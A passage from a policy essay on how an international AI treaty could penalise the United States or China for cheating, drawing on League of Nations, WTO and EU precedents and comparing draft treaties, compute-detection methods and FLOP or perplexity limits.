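Soviet troops attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, and the League Council expelled the Soviet Union two weeks later, on 14 December. Under Article 16(4), expulsion required the agreement of all the other Council members, so the Soviet Union could not use its permanent seat to veto the decision. The US State Department describes the vote as unanimous in its notes, but China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained and Iran and Peru were absent, so the vote met the requirement only on a loose reading.

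Expelling the Soviet Union from the League was much easier than imposing an oil embargo because no member had to give up any trade. Britain and France also had less reason to protect the Soviet Union than they had to protect Italy earlier, since they were already at war with Germany and the Soviet Union had made a pact with Hitler. But expulsion did not stop the invasion, and Finland gave up territory in March 1940 to end the war. The expulsion probably also strengthened the Soviet demand a few years later for a veto in the new United Nations.

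### Reverse consensus and trade retaliation

Trade law offers the best record of penalties against a great power. Under the system before the WTO, a ruling needed every member's agreement, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995 the WTO has used reverse consensus, which means a ruling stands unless every member opposes it, including the winner. The same rule applies to setting up a panel to hear a case and to authorising a penalty. Members have never used it to reject a ruling.

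If a country loses a WTO dispute and keeps breaking the rules, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods or withdraw other trade benefits. The WTO does not collect fines. *United States* (2021), a submission by the US trade office (USTR), explains that arbitrators must check that the level of retaliation is "equivalent" to the harm. The loser cannot appeal their decision, according to VOA.

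China has won two such awards against the United States. On 1 November 2019, arbitrators allowed it $3,579.128 million a year over how the United States calculates duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices, Third World Network reports. On 26 January 2022, they allowed another $645.121 million a year over American duties on subsidised Chinese goods (Raja, 2022, *China can seek $645 million in retaliation in US CVD dispute*). Together the awards come to about $4.2 billion a year.

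In the later case, China asked the arbitrators for $2.4 billion a year, while the United States argued for at most $106 million, MarketBeat's *WTO ruling finds China can penalize 645M worth of US goods* (2022) reports. Third World Network notes that both sides had agreed to use an Armington model, which treats the same product from different countries as similar but not identical and estimates how much buyers would switch between them if a duty changed. Their figures still differed by a factor of more than twenty. Arbitrators in an AI case would have no sales figures from which to estimate the harm of a secret training run.

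By January 2022, China had not used the WTO's 2019 award against the United States. It had meanwhile imposed tariffs on $110 billion of American goods in its trade war with the first Trump administration (Taipei Times, 2022). The penalties that the WTO authorised against the United States were therefore small compared with those that China imposed without waiting for the WTO.

They were also late. China had started the later case on 25 May 2012, according to USTR's *Countervailing Duty Measures on Certain Products from China*, so it waited almost ten years for a figure. WTO retaliation normally covers only the harm that continues after the authorisation, so the earlier years are free. Say that a violation lasts T years and brings a gain of g a year, and that a penalty of c a year starts after D years. Even a certain penalty deters only if

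c × (T − D) > g × T.

If a violation lasts twelve years and the penalty starts after ten, the annual penalty must be more than six times the violator's annual gain to exceed its total gain. The WTO limits the annual penalty to the annual harm, so a patient violator will often gain more than it loses.

Retaliation has still changed American policy. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the European Union to impose about $4 billion a year in retaliation for US tax breaks for exporters. The EU began in March 2004 with an extra 5% tariff on selected American goods and raised it by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax breaks that October. President George W. Bush also dropped his steel tariffs in December 2003, days before the EU was due to retaliate.

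The effect of retaliation depends heavily on the size of the country imposing it. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The United States did not change its law. Antigua and Barbuda had about 80,000 people at the time, so it could do little damage to the American economy, and higher tariffs would mostly have hurt its own shoppers. Neither China nor the United States would have this problem when retaliating against the other.

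### A court without judges

Reverse consensus protects rulings but not the appointment of judges. WTO members fill the Appellate Body's seven seats by ordinary consensus, so one country can block every appointment. The United States began doing this systematically in 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal requires three. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

A country that loses a WTO case can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges, because the members cannot adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal is complete. In September 2020, for example, a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed the next month, and the case has been stuck since. Other governments, including India and Indonesia, have done the same.

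The 2022 award to China was possible because it followed a ruling from July 2019, when the court could still hear appeals, according to AP's *Arbitrator Rules China Can Penalize U.S. Goods*. The US trade office blamed the award on "erroneous Appellate Body interpretations". American governments of both parties had complained for years that the judges created obligations nobody had negotiated and missed their 90-day deadline. Some other members accepted parts of this criticism but did not think it justified closing the court.

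The seats are still empty in 2026. About 130 members support a proposal to start filling them, but the United States has rejected it more than ninety times. Since 2020, the EU, China and dozens of other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. This arrangement does not help anyone who wins a case against the United States, which has not joined.

An AI treaty could avoid this failure with a few short provisions. Judges could stay in office until their successors arrived, and a ruling could take effect if nobody had decided the appeal within, say, 30 days. The court would also need secure funding, since the United States insisted on sharp limits to the Appellate Body's budget in late 2019. These measures would give the injured country legal authority to retaliate, though they would not make a great power obey a ruling.

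### The European deficit rules

The EU requires governments to keep their annual deficits below 3% of GDP. Countries that use the euro can face fines if they exceed the limit and do too little about it. In the original procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended each step, and the finance ministers had to approve it by a qualified majority, with votes weighted by country size.

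Germany had demanded strict budget rules before it would give up its currency, but both it and France later broke them. On 25 November 2003 the European Commission asked ministers to put both countries on formal notice, the last stage before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and enough governments sided with them to block the move. The ministers suspended both procedures. In July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension, but it did not rule that ministers had to approve the Commission's recommendations. The governments loosened the rules in 2005.

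After the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule. Under a 2011 regulation, a fine of 0.2% of GDP takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. France and Germany could no longer escape a fine by assembling a blocking minority. They would need to persuade most of the other governments to vote publicly for leniency.

But a fine reaches the ministers only if the Commission proposes it. In 2015 the Commission recommended giving France two more years to reduce its deficit. The following year, an interviewer asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why it treated France leniently. He answered, "because it is France".

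Spain and Portugal came closer to paying. In July 2016 ministers agreed that both had failed to take effective action, which required the Commission to make a recommendation about fines. A fine of 0.2% of GDP would have been just over €2 billion for Spain. The Commission had the power to reduce the fines, and it recommended zero for both countries. The ministers did not object within ten days, so the recommendation took effect. The voting rule, which was meant to protect fines, also made it harder for ministers to overturn their cancellation.

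The Commission had a reasonable argument. Spain's unemployment rate was about 20%, and a fine would have increased the deficit it was supposed to reduce. Any automatic system will sometimes demand a penalty that does more harm than good, and the people running it will look for a way to avoid imposing it. If the treaty does not give them a narrow exception for such cases, they may well stop reporting violations.

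No country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit under these rules. A reform in 2024 replaced the fine of 0.2% of GDP with smaller ones of up to 0.05% every six months, partly in the hope that the Commission would be more willing to use them. That July the EU opened new procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy.

But the EU has collected fines for false figures. Spain paid €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and Austria paid about €26.8 million in 2018 over Salzburg's accounts. These cases were politically easier because the fines were small and regional authorities were mainly at fault. They also depended on whether a reported number was wrong, which is easier to judge than whether a government has made enough effort. In an AI treaty, a false declaration of how many chips a site holds would be a better basis for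 a penalty than a judgment that a state had acted in bad faith.

The Commission's position in these cases resembles that of a chief inspector who alone could open proceedings against the United States or China. Either country would put enormous pressure on that person. Letting the injured party start the process, as the WTO does, would be safer.

### Retaliation in proportion to the harm

WTO penalties did more than the others mainly because the injured country could impose them itself. The EU did not need to persuade Japan or Brazil to join its tariffs in 2004. The League needed about fifty governments to give up trade over a war in which many had no direct interest. When a country broke the EU deficit rules, no single victim had a strong reason to insist on punishment. If the United States or China hid a large training run, the other would have the motive and the means to act.

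The limit on retaliation also helps, because a violator that knows the maximum penalty has less reason to leave the treaty, and a false accusation does limited damage. But the limit weakens deterrence when the gain from cheating is much larger than any harm that arbitrators can prove. A government that believed one secret model could give it a lasting military advantage would accept a few billion dollars in tariffs.

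Negotiators could avoid the argument about money by measuring the penalty in compute. In the earlier example of a hidden Chinese cluster, the forbidden run reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by day 30. The treaty could deduct twice that amount from the violator's future allowance, which would keep total training down but would need the violator's cooperation. Or it could let the injured party train an extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which that party could do without anyone's help. That would restore the balance between the two countries but add to the training that the treaty was meant to limit.

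## What would the draft AI treaties do if the United States or China cheated?

The most detailed drafts of an AI treaty are two published in the autumn of 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. The researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if somebody built it with anything like today's methods. The first draft would let a majority of governments order an inspection in the United States or China and find either country in violation, whereas the second would let either country block both steps. A great power determined to cheat could get past both drafts, but under the first it would have to defy a majority vote.

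The September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The revised draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed that November. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the limit in the earlier examples and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared, monitored site.

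A large hidden cluster would therefore violate either treaty whatever it was doing. The accuser would not have to prove bad intentions either, because both drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The main difference between them is who decides:

| Decision | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
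| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a violation and responding to it | Majority | Consensus |
| Ordering chips switched off | The treaty agency | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The treaty agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Amending the treaty | All parties, with no objections | The council, by consensus |

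### A hidden cluster under majority voting

Suppose China suspects that the United States is running 20,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared building on an air base. Under Article XI of the September draft, China notifies the United States, the council and the agency's director-general. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

At the rates given earlier, a cluster of this size needs about 35 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. A run that began when the complaint arrived could pass the limit before the United States had to acknowledge the complaint. Scher and colleagues, whose draft has the same deadlines, chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten seemed too long for AI, and they admit that five may also be too long.

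The United States replies that the building holds ordinary air force computers. China then asks for a challenge inspection. Under *Article III*, each of the fifteen council members has one vote, so eight votes are enough to approve it if everyone takes part. The United States has no veto, but it can vote in its own case and would need seven other governments to help it defeat the request. A boycott would be easier, because the council needs ten members present and the United States and five other members could prevent the vote by staying away. The drafters could fix this by counting absent members towards the quorum.

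If the vote passes, the United States has 24 hours to open the building. During that time, officials from the agency or other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both countries must also approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would make it harder for the United States to reject people when they arrive. But the United States could still veto the inspection by never approving anyone for the list.

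Suppose the United States keeps inspectors out and the council finds it in violation. The September draft lists four possible responses. The council can require more monitoring or restrictions, require the United States to give up AI hardware, "call for sanctions", or recommend that parties take protective actions. The first two are orders to a government that is already ignoring the council, and the others only ask other countries to act. Even a vote of fourteen to one would not oblige the Netherlands or South Korea to impose sanctions, just as the General Assembly's 1951 resolution for an embargo on China did not bind its members.

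Article VI of the draft contains a stronger tool, though the list of penalties omits it. Parties may sell AI chips, and the machines that make them, only with the agency's authorisation. The agency must consider whether a buyer of the machines might leave the treaty. If the agency refused every shipment to the United States, its refusal would bind the Dutch and South Korean sellers too. They might still ignore it, and it would not affect the 20,000 chips already on the air base.

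### The same cluster when both powers must agree

Under the November draft, a Chinese complaint against the United States would not get past the exchange of letters. A challenge inspection requires consensus in a council whose only members are the two countries, so the United States would vote no and there would be no inspection.

The finding of violation would almost certainly fail in the same way. The consensus rule covers "all proactive" council decisions, and lawyers could dispute whether such a finding is proactive. But the draft contains no other voting rule for it, and in a council of two the only alternative to consensus is to let the accuser decide alone.

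Article VII looks more promising because it requires no council vote. If the technical body cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they are off. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could cancel the shutdown. The article also mentions devices that would let the council disable chips remotely. The council would presumably need American agreement to use them, and nobody building a secret cluster would install them.

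Adding members to the council would make this worse. The draft allows the council to expand, but under a consensus rule each new member gets a veto. If Russia joined, for example, it could protect China from an inspection that China itself was too embarrassed to block.

The November draft does protect China's ability to gather evidence. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both, unfiltered. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. An American engineer who reported the cluster could seek asylum in China, since the draft requires parties to offer it to whistleblowers. The United States could not shut this work down with a vote, the way Russia shut down the work of the UN investigators in Syria.

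But other governments would see much less. Inspectors report to the council, and only the United States and China get the unfiltered information. The September draft requires the agency to give every party enough information to judge for itself if it finds that a declared training run breaks the rules. Under the November terms, the Dutch government might have to decide whether to cut off the United States based on Chinese intelligence, and it would probably want better evidence.

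### Leaving the treaty

The United States might prefer to withdraw. Both drafts require 12 months' notice and a declaration that extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests. During those 12 months, the departing state must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. On paper, this is far harsher than any penalty in Article XI, because a government that obeyed it would lose most of its AI industry.

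A government already hiding a cluster would have little reason to obey. If it kept the 20,000 chips running through the notice period, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 250 times the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as putting key AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it, but did not write any into the draft.

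The withdrawal terms also apply to a country whose rival has cheated. If China wanted to leave because the United States had cheated and blocked every inspection, it would still have to surrender its own chips. China would probably stop complying instead. An AI treaty should let a party leave on easier terms if its main rival has broken the rules or refused inspectors, though a dishonest government could then invent a complaint to qualify.

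Governments could still act alone under Article XII, which lets a party with "credible evidence" take protective actions, including military force, without asking the council first. The council reviews those actions afterwards, but either great power could presumably block criticism of its own actions too.

### Why accept a veto?

Scher and colleagues justify the veto mainly by arguing that the council should reflect who has power over AI, since no agreement is viable without the United States and China. They also expect each country to trust only its own analysis, and they want to give the treaty bodies only as much authority as they need. With only two countries on the council, rules can change quickly as the technology changes. The consensus requirement also makes the treaty harder to weaken, since a government under pressure from its companies could not raise the limits alone.

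The last argument is strong, but it supports a veto only over changing the rules, not over inspecting someone suspected of breaking them. The argument from power is more general. Both snapback and the Baruch Plan support it, since each time the great powers giving up a veto expected someone else to be punished. It is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing letting a fifteen-member council order inspectors onto its military bases.

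The treaty's enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate, but the drafters aimed its nonproliferation measures mainly at countries outside the agreement rather than at cheating by the United States or China. In an August 2025 talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that the plan relies heavily on countries following the rules. He also argued that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it would kill the people who built it along with everyone else.

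If both governments expected a secret superintelligence to kill their own populations, the veto would hardly matter. Each would put G, the gain from cheating in the deterrence condition p × C > G, below zero, so it would not cheat even without a penalty. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

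Most violations would fall well short of superintelligence. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would exceed the MIRI limit tenfold. It could be useful for hacking or weapons design, and many companies have trained models of that size without causing a catastrophe. A government could sincerely fear superintelligence and still think that one model slightly over the limit was safe. It could also stop fearing superintelligence after an election or a change of leader. A penalty matters most in these cases, but the November draft has none that would work against its two main parties.

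Majority voting would handle cheating by the United States or China somewhat better than a veto system would. If either country refused to admit inspectors after a vote of twelve to three, the refusal would itself be evidence of cheating, and it would give the Dutch or Japanese government a public reason to restrict exports. Majority voting would also give smaller countries more reason to join. Under the November draft, the council can amend the treaty without their consent, so they could be bound by limits that Washington and Beijing chose.

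Apart from any punishment, the September draft has the advantage that neither the United States nor China could block appointments or the budget alone. A majority can appoint the other council members and adopt the budget, and a two-thirds majority of the council can appoint the director-general. Under consensus, either country could refuse to agree a budget or leave the director-general's post vacant, as the United States did with the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body. Even with majority voting, either could exercise something like a veto by withholding its contributions, because the draft bases contributions on the UN scale, under which the two countries together pay about two fifths.

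### A veto over permission and a veto over punishment

A veto's effect depends on which decisions require consensus. If the council needs consensus to punish a violator, a veto helps the violator by blocking the punishment. The same veto would restrain a company that needed consensus to start a training run, because the run couldn't begin without agreement.

Article IV of the November draft uses a veto of the second sort. Suppose an American company wants to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a general-purpose model at a declared site in Texas. It must submit its code and data, and the run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. The Chinese inspector can therefore block the run by not signing, without anyone having to prove a violation or persuade the Netherlands to give up any trade. The September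 draft instead let a run go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

Letting a foreign inspector veto permission for a training run does well on most of the five tests. The company's government cannot outvote the inspector, and no third country has to help. The refusal comes before the run instead of years after it. If the suspicion is false, the company loses time and some revenue, a much smaller injustice than an embargo.

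But China could also refuse in order to hold back American companies, since the draft does not require inspectors to give a reason. The United States could do the same to Chinese companies, so both countries would have something to lose from repeated refusals. The draft also lets the technical body exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either country can veto an exemption. If permission became too hard to get, both would have less reason to stay in the treaty.

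The injured country could also use these refusals as a penalty. Under Article V of the November draft, the technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, even from a factory in Arizona to a data centre in Texas, and China could veto the approval. Sales of chipmaking machines between parties need the council's consensus. China could respond to the hidden cluster by refusing the United States every approval it needed, without calling this a sanction. The United States might ignore the refusals, but that would openly break the treaty, and satellites and suppliers' records could show it.

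A veto over permission to train cannot stop a government that trains without asking. For example, a government with 20,000 chips hidden on an air base will not invite a Chinese inspector to approve its training run. The rule therefore works for declared sites, but stopping training at hidden ones still depends on detection and inspections, where the veto in the November draft would help the cheater.

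The drafters could easily change some of this by dropping the consensus rule and keeping the November draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The United States and China could then each demand up to 20 inspections a year as of right. The limit makes sense as protection against harassment, but a country that can refuse every inspection doesn't need it. One of the drafters' own precedents, the 1991 START I nuclear treaty, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and neither side needed the other's agreement for each one.

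The same reasoning applies to emergency limits. If AI methods suddenly improve, the director-general can lower the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either great power can therefore restore the higher limit by withholding its approval. It would be safer to keep an emergency limit in force until both agreed to lift it. But a careless director-general could then do lasting damage to the industry, so the drafters might add a review after six months by experts whom neither country could dismiss.

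### Leaving enforcement to the home government

Other proposals rely more on each state to control its own companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would regulate models above a compute threshold. Government AI safety institutes would test these models during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to pause development.

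The treaty gives states "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", and its recommendations contain no penalty for a government that refuses to enforce them. The proposal says the treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so others would have to accept its results. An American institute would judge American models, and the American government would decide whether to stop them. This could work well against a reckless company, but a government that wanted a model for itself could pressure the institute to pass it.

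Scholefield and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others that has a clearer penalty. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that lost its certificate could not veto the restrictions, but other governments would still have to enforce them. Those governments would find American or Chinese AI products much harder to give up than a small country's.

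*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators unusually strong powers. They could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The plan calls for these regulators to be adequately independent of politicians. Its first phase is a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence. It doesn't address the risk that a state itself will defect until the next phase, after national rules are in place.

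The independence requirement suits China poorly, because Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party and local officials often have reasons to protect companies that bring investment to their city. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model. Its regulators are not independent of the Party either, but they are technically competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors. A treaty could require competent AI regulators who work alongside international inspectors, without requiring China to change its political system.

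Central control would help if a provincial government were hiding a company's cluster from Beijing, but it would make things worse if Beijing itself were hiding the cluster from other countries. Even a formally independent American regulator would have much the same difficulty with a secret cluster that the president had approved.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) stress that governments can constrain AI development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Outside auditors would be especially useful because they make it harder for a regulator to clear its own government's project. But if a country failed an audit, someone would still have to act on the result. If restraint is each country's best choice only while the other is also restrained, the other country's natural response would be to abandon the limits too.

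MIRI's drafts combine international inspections with domestic punishment. Article IX of both drafts requires each party to create or empower an agency that penalises people and organisations for forbidden AI research. The penalties must be severe enough to deter, but each country writes its own. As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms for leaking atomic secrets under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They also suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Soviet draft atomic treaty of 1946 also used this label, and it had the same weakness of leaving punishment to national law.

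Domestic penalties have advantages when the cheat is a company rather than its government. The police can enter the building the same day, and a chief executive who might ignore a trade dispute would worry about prison. Neither great power needs the other's vote to prosecute its own citizens. Article IV also requires a government that discovers an illegal training run to report and halt it, which gives an honest government a quick way to show that it was not involved.

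A treaty could build on this by giving the home government, say, 48 hours after it receives credible evidence of a hidden cluster to shut the site down and admit inspectors. If it missed the deadline, the treaty would treat the violation as the government's own. This would avoid arguments about whether officials had secretly approved the project. A government could still let a company finish its training run, then shut the site and put the managers on trial while an intelligence agency kept a copy of the model. To be cleared, the government should therefore also have to give inspectors the training records and prove that every copy of the model is gone, which is much harder than proving that a building is empty.

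## Which compute and model violations could trigger a penalty without a vote?

A penalty can start without a vote only if the treaty names an event that Washington and Beijing can both observe and neither can easily dispute. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that a pact could work without trust if it tied shared warning signs to enforceable brakes. These signs are hard to choose because a rival can see almost nothing of a dangerous model on an intelligence agency's servers, whereas a late form is easy to spot though it does little harm. Refusing an inspector is probably the best trigger available, although a refusal harms nobody by itself.

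The table ranks six candidate violations by how easily a rival could prove them. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Trigger | What a rival can observe | What the accused can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusing an inspector | A team at the gate and a clock | Whether the request was valid, and whether partial access counts |
| 2. Missing declaration | No form by the deadline | Very little |
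| 3. Public release of weights | A file that anyone can download | Whether the government allowed it or a thief did it |
| 4. Undeclared cluster | Cooling equipment and power lines, if the site is large | What is inside the building |
| 5. Training run above a FLOP limit | Nothing from outside | The count, and what belongs to one run |
| 6. Model above a capability limit | Test scores, if the owner submits the right model | The test, the score and what it means |

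The most dangerous events are mostly near the bottom. A missing declaration is easy to prove, but a cheating government would file a false one on time. Declarations are still useful because they make any large unlisted cluster a breach, as in the MIRI drafts.

### What satellites and sales records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt building of only 2,000 square metres needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for its size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

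The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But at the rates given earlier, a 5-megawatt site, which satellites might miss, would reach 10^25 FLOP in only two months. The 10^24 limit in the MIRI drafts is even harder to monitor by satellite, since 1,000 H100s reach it in a month.

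Sales records cover more chips but are less useful for locating them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It has located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to miss, but if they were spread over a hundred sites of 10,000, each site would be near the limit of what satellites can find.

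These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide compute. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones, and they conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the compute limit falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records don't reliably distinguish AI data centres from cryptocurrency mines, which also draw steady power day and night. A satellite image is therefore enough reason to send inspectors, but weak grounds for an embargo.

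In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Chips are easier to track because only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need.

If inspectors recorded each new chip at the factory, a gap in the count could trigger a penalty without a vote. Say a country has received a million chips and inspectors can find only 960,000. The government would probably blame breakage, so the treaty should count a chip as intact until an inspector has seen it destroyed. This rule would work much less well for the millions of chips sold before the treaty.

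### Counting operations at a declared site

At a site they can enter, inspectors need to establish what the chips have been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

At the earlier rates, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can prove how it used 30 million of them, the remaining 6 million are too few for a forbidden run at that site. But the unexplained hours from ten such sites could be combined to perform almost 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit on unexplained hours would therefore have to apply to the country's total.

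Proving what the chips did is difficult. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work and compare results, but they would need a data centre that both countries trusted with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they survey need years of research before they can be used, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers six ways to check a country's large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. A determined state could probably get round these until research advances much further. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these sooner,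 but a whistleblower programme works only if enough people know about the violation and one of them is willing to talk.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. They say some of these methods are more mature than others. The joint authorship is encouraging, but an automatic penalty for exceeding a FLOP limit would need records that the accused government could not plausibly call fake, and those do not exist yet.

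### Why a limit in FLOP goes out of date

A FLOP limit caps the amount of computation, but the danger comes from what that computation produces. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, responded to a proposal for shared limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

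backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but it does not rescue a limit of 10^26, since some very capable models were still below it.

Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would impose an outright ban from 10^24 FLOP, another from 10^25 and two more from 10^27. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the bans at 10^27 would not have covered them, although both of those plans would require licences from 10^25. Since June 2026, Anthropic has suggested that regulation of large developers should start at 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

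A compute limit can become outdated within a few years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. (The rate is invented, but not extreme.) The ability would take 10^25 FLOP in just over two years and 10^24 in just over four. A month-long training run would need 100,000 H100s now, 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Satellites should find a site with 100,000 H100s unless someone has hidden it, but would probably miss one with 1,000.

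Lowering the limit every year would keep the ability forbidden, but the treaty would soon ban runs too small for anyone to detect. Either great power could also normally veto each reduction. The drafters could avoid that by writing a schedule into the treaty, such as one that cuts the limit to a third of its previous level every year unless both governments agree to stop.

### Could a treaty limit the model instead?

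Kaplan was answering a proposal from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word fragment, so a lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%.

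*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. It quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once scores reach about 0.68 to 0.7. The plan is for companies, but a treaty could borrow the idea. Developers could not use better algorithms to evade a limit on prediction, as they can with a FLOP limit.

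Kaplan supports sharing the measurements but thinks they make a poor limit on their own. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage when the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same pretraining score but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

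In oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 scores about 0.876 on OpenAI's scale and o3 scores about 0.902. A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores higher on the capability index (149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5).

Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's score by changing how they train it or format the test, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. Manipulating scores is a worse problem under a treaty than in a voluntary scheme, because a government facing an embargo would have a strong reason to do it.

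The scores are also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts text into more fragments per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per fragment. Cotra and Denain explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. A rival cannot repeat that test without the text, and developers could train on the text if OpenAI published it.

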